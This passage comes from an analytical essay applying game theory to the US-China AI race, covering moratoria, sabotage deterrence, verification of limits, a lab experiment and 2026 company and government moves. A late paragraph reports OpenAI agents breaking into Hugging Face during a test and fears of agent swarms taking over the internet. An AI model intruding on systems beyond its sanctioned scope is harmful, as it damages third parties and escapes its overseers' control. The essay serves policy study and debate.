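| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the top row, both states race if C is below 1.6. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a stag hunt. If C is above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

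A capability gap between the states makes a joint pause harder. With the top row's values and a gap of 0.2, the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both make the same choice. The follower will now join a pause only if C is at least 3.6, because racing is its best chance of catching up. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the follower races. This is a problem for anyone who wants a long American lead as the basis for a safety agreement. An essay in Lawfare also favours a truce between close competitors, but its reason is that both could then get advanced AI at about the same time and keep the balance of power.

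The model probably makes a moratorium look better than it would be. In the model, a state that "pauses" still develops superintelligence, with enough precautions to remove all risk, and one of the two states still wins. A real ban would postpone the prize, perhaps for decades, and might leave some of the danger in place. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is limited at present but growing as governments take the risk more seriously.

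Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, also arrive at the stag hunt, but by emphasising what the two countries could gain together from trade and from avoiding mistakes. Their argument does not depend on superintelligence being dangerous. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each state.

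### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace, whereas Root's countries end up sabotaging each other. They think no great power would stand by while a rival came close to dominating it or to losing control of a dangerous AI. It would first spy on the project and secretly corrupt its training. It might then target the data centre's power or cooling systems with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missiles. If each side expects this, neither will try to seize a monopoly. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and believe it already exists. Burying the data centres would not end it, because construction could take three to five times as long and hackers and disloyal staff could still get in.

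Much of what Hendrycks and colleagues propose follows Schelling and the arms controllers. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty kept both superpowers vulnerable to retaliation, and they want similar understandings that neither side will fortify its data centres. They also want governments to make clear in advance how they would escalate, and to build the largest data centres far from cities. Inspections would help prevent attacks on data centres that only run chatbots.

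A country with well-protected nuclear missiles can wait to retaliate until it has been attacked, but a country that wants to sabotage a rival's AI project has to act before the rival finishes. Each government must therefore guess how close the other is, knowing that it may not get another chance. This brings back some of the pressure to act early that Schelling was trying to remove.

It also creates new ways to miscalculate. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend cyberattacks that are hard to detect, and note that the results of training an AI are difficult to predict even when nothing is wrong. Engineers could therefore mistake a fault for an attack, much as a radar operator could mistake seagulls for bombers. To prevent needless escalation, they want each side's readiness to sabotage the other's projects to be common knowledge. That would help, but a government that knows its rival is willing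 to sabotage a project may still not know whether the rival has just done so.

Some critics do not find the threat credible. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND analyst argues that it lacks credibility because neither country could do much without using nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over activity that looks harmless, though they add that it might take the risk if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. Brinkmanship partly answers the critics, because the threat of a small cyberattack that might escalate out of control is more credible than the threat of a deliberate war.

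Deterrence needs a promise as well as a threat. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that other countries might take extreme action against the United States because they fear its AI, even if the dominance they fear is technically impossible. The paper suggests that the United States show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. Schelling made the same point about nuclear deterrence.

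### Whether there is a race

Critics of the term "AI race" doubt that AI has a single prize or a finishing line. Babic and Wong call the term a misnomer, partly because one country's use of an AI model does not stop another from using it. Anyone can download and run the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek, for instance. Even Abraham and colleagues, who model a race between two countries, describe several overlapping races among states, companies and researchers. They note that the two countries may have different aims, with the United States caring more about building the most advanced models and China more about putting models to use across its economy.

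The word "race" may also help create the rivalry it describes. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Technology companies, which would benefit from lighter regulation, do much of the lobbying. Alibaba's plan shows that at least one Chinese company has superintelligence as a goal, but not that China has a national strategy to build it. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may start racing if it comes to believe the United States already is.

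Schelling's surprise-attack game shows how talk of a race could cause one. When striking first gains 0.5, each side holds back as long as it thinks the chance that the other will attack regardless is at most 0.5. If talk of a race raises that estimate from 0.4 to 0.6 on both sides, both switch from restraint to racing, even though the technology and both governments' aims are unchanged. This argument is strongest if the game is a stag hunt, because in a prisoner's dilemma the countries would race with or without such talk.

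Treating each country as one player hides other pressures too. Roussel and colleagues concede that an American president faces an election every four years and may prefer policies that bring quick benefits to ones that serve the country in the long run.

### An illustration with Schelling's matrix

A small change to the matrix from Schelling's surprise-attack game is enough to compare most of these positions. Let h be the gain from racing alone, as before, and let joint racing be worth −d instead of 0. The payoffs to one country are then:

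| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 1 | −h |
| Race | h | −d |

If h is greater than 1, a country does better by racing when its rival holds back. If d is greater than h, it does better by holding back when its rival races, because losing the race does less harm than joining it. The following values are illustrations, not estimates.

| h | d | Best reply if rival holds back | Best reply if rival races | Game |
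|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | Hold back | Race | Stag hunt |
| 1.5 | 0 | Race | Race | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1.5 | 2 | Race | Hold back | Chicken |
| 0.5 | 2 | Hold back | Hold back | Restraint is dominant |

In a deadlock, joint racing is worth more than joint restraint, so d is negative. With h at 3 and d at −2, for example, both countries race and neither regrets it. Deterrence reduces the average gain from racing alone, as unreliable surprise did in Schelling's original game. If sabotage stops half of all lone projects and a stopped project is worth 0, an h of 1.5 falls to 0.75, which turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

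The matrix counts a lone racer's gain as its rival's loss and leaves out the possibility that the racer brings disaster on both. Suppose that, in the game of chicken above, racing alone creates a danger that lowers each country's payoff by 1. The lone racer then gets 0.5 instead of 1.5, and its rival gets −2.5 instead of −1.5. The game becomes a stag hunt, in which each country prefers to hold back if the other does. If the other races, it prefers to race too, because giving way would now leave it with −2.5, which is worse than the −2 it gets when both race.

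Supporters of racing, of a moratorium and of deterrence could all use this matrix, and they disagree mainly about its payoffs. Critics of the word "race" object to the matrix itself, because it reduces many companies, agencies and governments to two players who each make one choice.

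## What divides the views: evidence from companies, experiments and negotiations

Evidence about the payoffs could narrow the disagreement over the AI race. The most useful evidence concerns what a lead is worth, whether rivals could catch each other breaking an agreement, and how companies and governments behave when they fear falling behind.

### What a lead is worth

The case for racing depends on a lasting lead, and leads in AI have so far been too short to be a strong basis for permanent dominance. Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that US companies at the frontier are "rarely more than a few months apart", as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). The best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only some months behind the American leaders. The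 strongest of them in early December was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). But these comparisons cover only released models, and the leading companies have stronger unreleased ones.

Months are also a poor measure of a lead when progress is speeding up. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research.

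Suppose a leader is six months ahead and then doubles its speed. If the follower does not speed up, after a year it will need eighteen months at its own pace to reach where the leader is then. If the follower doubles its speed too, the gap in capability stays the same, but the follower can cover it in three months. METR's estimate covers one company, so it shows only that leads could widen. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei describes the acceleration as industry-wide, which would make the second case more likely, at least among American companies.

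Repeating METR's measurement on unreleased models at several companies in both countries would show which case is closer to the truth. It would be much harder to find out whether a lead in AI brings a decisive military advantage, an assumption Katzke and Futerman share with supporters of racing.

Short leads also limit what one country can do alone. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the danger. The United States could not take that much extra time by itself and expect to stay ahead of a rival that is months behind. Aschenbrenner's plan to use an American lead for safety work has the same problem, unless the lead grows first. Amodei wants to coordinate with China while keeping export controls on chips.

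### Catching a cheat

During the nuclear testing pause of 1958, each side needed to know only whether the other had exploded a bomb. A limit on AI would have to cover activities that are much harder to detect. Satellites can spot a large data centre, but from outside, chips training a forbidden model look much like chips running a model for customers. Better training methods leave almost no physical trace, and they reduce the number of chips a cheat would need. It is probably hardest to tell whether a company is using its newest model to design the next one.

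Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that AI chips should occasionally store a snapshot of the model they are training, which inspectors could compare with the owner's account of the training run. Amodei prefers embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with much the same access as employees, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic has begun working with some. Embedded evaluators could check compliance with rules that satellites could not, such as Anthropic's new experimental rule to wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it to improve future models.

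Early detection matters because a cheat gains ground only until its rivals find out and respond. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) calculate how far ahead a cheat can get in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. If two companies agree to work at half speed and one secretly works at full speed for six months, it gains a lead of three months of full-speed progress. If its rival finds out after two months, the lead is only one month. Early detection therefore acts like a lower Q, the chance of surprise in Schelling's game.

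But knowing more about a rival can also be dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams that differ in capability and choose how many safety precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, and the winner's precautions determine the chance that its AI is safe. In one case, there are two teams, neither values the other's victory, and their capabilities can differ by up to twice the delay from full precautions. If neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, both take full precautions and there is no risk. If both know everything, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. A lead equal to a fifth of the delay from full precautions leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster, and the average over all possible leads is about 42 per cent.

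The two results are compatible. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once, so they can use what they know about a rival only to judge how much safety to give up. Companies that can change speed later can also use that knowledge to punish cheating. The best inspector would therefore report whether a company had kept to the limit without revealing how advanced its models were. That may be difficult. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

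A company could test how well inspection works by admitting inspectors, secretly staging a forbidden training run and timing how long they took to find it. This would not show whether inspectors could find a secret data centre in another country, which is a job for intelligence agencies.

### When companies can afford to slow down

In 2019, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, listed five conditions that favour cooperation on safety in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. Companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other to do so, gain more from joint cooperation, lose less by cooperating alone, gain less by cheating, and suffer more when everyone cheats. Schelling's modified matrix shows how these conditions can substitute for one another. A company that expects its rival to hold back with probability q should also hold back if

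**q(1 − h) > (1 − q)(h − d),**

where h is the gain from racing alone and d is the harm from joint racing. With h at 0.5 and d at 0, q has to exceed 50 per cent. Raising d to 0.3 lowers that to about 29 per cent, so companies that take the shared danger more seriously need less trust.

Fudenberg and Koh ask when profit alone would make two companies slow down. In their model, each company continuously chooses a speed between 0 and 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g below 1. Whenever the leading company's capability is ahead of safety, a disaster may permanently end both companies' profits. A company's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at the lower rate β. The companies can race at full speed or "pace", keeping their capability level with safety.

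If the risk of disaster per unit of time is a constant λ whenever capability is ahead of safety, joint pacing is stable when

**λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β),**

and joint racing is stable when

**λ ≤ (1 − g)α.**

The thresholds differ because a company that slows down loses some growth, but is spared some of the harm from the other company's growth only if the other slows down too. Between the thresholds, both companies slowing down and neither slowing down are stable outcomes, much as in a stag hunt.

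The table uses α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3. One unit of time is how long a racing company takes to gain one unit of capability.

| Risk of disaster, λ | Stable outcomes if progress is visible | Longest detection delay at which pacing survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Racing | Pacing is never stable |
| 0.7 | Racing or pacing | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | Racing or pacing | 0.61 |
| 1.1 | Pacing | Any delay |

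In the middle rows, inspectors have to work faster when the risk is lower, because a cheat has less to fear from a disaster. Hidden progress also makes joint racing stable at every level of risk, so even the highest risk does not guarantee restraint.

The model probably understates the companies' reasons to slow down, because it includes only their lost profits and leaves out the harm to everyone else. However, it has only two companies, and a third that refused to slow down could spoil the bargain.

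### A race in the laboratory

Models assume that players calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on what people do. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 finished. Each played a technology company racing against one rival. In every round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

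The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk, p, of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

Over an average race of nine rounds, two players who always choose safe get 59 points each, which is half the prize plus one point a round. Two players who always choose unsafe get 68(1 − p) each. Both players therefore score higher by always choosing safe once p exceeds about 13 per cent. If players must make the same choice in every round, the game is a deadlock when p is 10 per cent and a stag hunt when p is 60 or 90 per cent.

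Even so, players chose unsafe about 56 per cent of the time at both higher risks, compared with 64 per cent at the lowest. At a maximum risk of 90 per cent, two players who were always unsafe could expect fewer than 7 points each. The temptation to cheat a little may explain some of the unsafe choices. A player whose rival is always safe can win the whole prize by choosing unsafe once in nine rounds, with only a 10 per cent chance of a setback.

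Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be safer at 90 per cent than at 60, and that attitudes to risk would affect their choices. Neither prediction held. The evidence on falling behind comes from a later, exploratory analysis. When both players had just chosen safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, but this was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the analysis. Among players who had just chosen unsafe, however, the estimates suggest that those who were ahead were slightly more likely to do so again. The evidence that players copied each other is stronger. A rival's unsafe choice more than doubled the odds that a player would choose unsafe in the next round.

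Such a game can show that competition tempts people to take risks, but not how often companies or governments will give in. The players were strangers competing for a few pounds, and they could not negotiate, inspect each other or build a reputation. A setback hurt only the winner, but an AI disaster could hurt everyone. Companies and governments also decide through boards, investors, ministries and elections, which might make them more careful or more reckless than a single player.

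### What companies have said and done

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI if that becomes necessary. The statement does not call for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies as increasingly convinced that AI may have to slow down, but afraid to slow down alone.

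Signing a statement requires little of a company, so what the companies did next is better evidence. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals. He later revealed that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its safety training. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, quoted OpenAI's safety chief as saying that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in tests of whether it behaved as intended.

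On 18 November, Google released its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis (2026) in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, although DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, had publicly supported pacing.

The delays at Anthropic and OpenAI seem to contradict the claim that no company can ever hold back alone. But both companies also had selfish reasons to delay, since a stolen model helps competitors and an unreliable one drives away customers. OpenAI also released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Google's releases suggest that its rivals' caution had not slowed it down. They do not prove that it neglected safety, because a company can release models often without training them any faster.

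None of this shows whether the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. It would help to see whether a company slows down once it can verify that its rivals have.

Companies may need a government's help even to try slowing down together, because some agreements between competitors to do so could be illegal. So far the US government has offered something weaker, a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that President Trump and six AI companies signed in late September (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Critics of government limits worry that such limits would mainly protect established companies from new competitors.

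### What governments have agreed

AI played a small part when Trump visited Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* found no explicit mention of technological competition in either government's account of the meeting. When Xi visited Washington in September, the two leaders agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety. They also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to the White House account in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei welcomed a new US–China hotline for reporting AI incidents.

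This is real progress in four months, and it suggests that both governments see some shared danger. But a hotline does not slow either country's AI, so even two governments in a deadlock could agree to one. Such an agreement is therefore weak evidence that they would accept limits.

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share warnings of serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, while the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The two governments may have stayed out because they reject such promises, or only because they prefer to deal with each other directly.

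Narrow cooperation on safety is worth having even without a slowdown. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. If an American system broke into Chinese networks in this way, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate, and a hotline would let Washington explain. Schelling wanted Soviet observers in the United States for much the same reason.

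Joint safety research could also make a later slowdown easier. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, with the values used above, racing is the only stable outcome at a risk of 0.4. If cooperation raises the speed of safety research from 0.5 to 0.7, the lower threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.3, and pacing becomes stable too. Racing remains stable, so the companies would still need some way to coordinate.

The main objection is that narrow cooperation does not slow the race. If AI starts improving itself faster than people can learn to control it, a warning after an incident may come too late. Governments might also cite the hotline as a reason to put off harder negotiations. A better test of their intentions would be whether either government reports an embarrassing accident through the hotline or accepts an inspected limit that slows its own progress.
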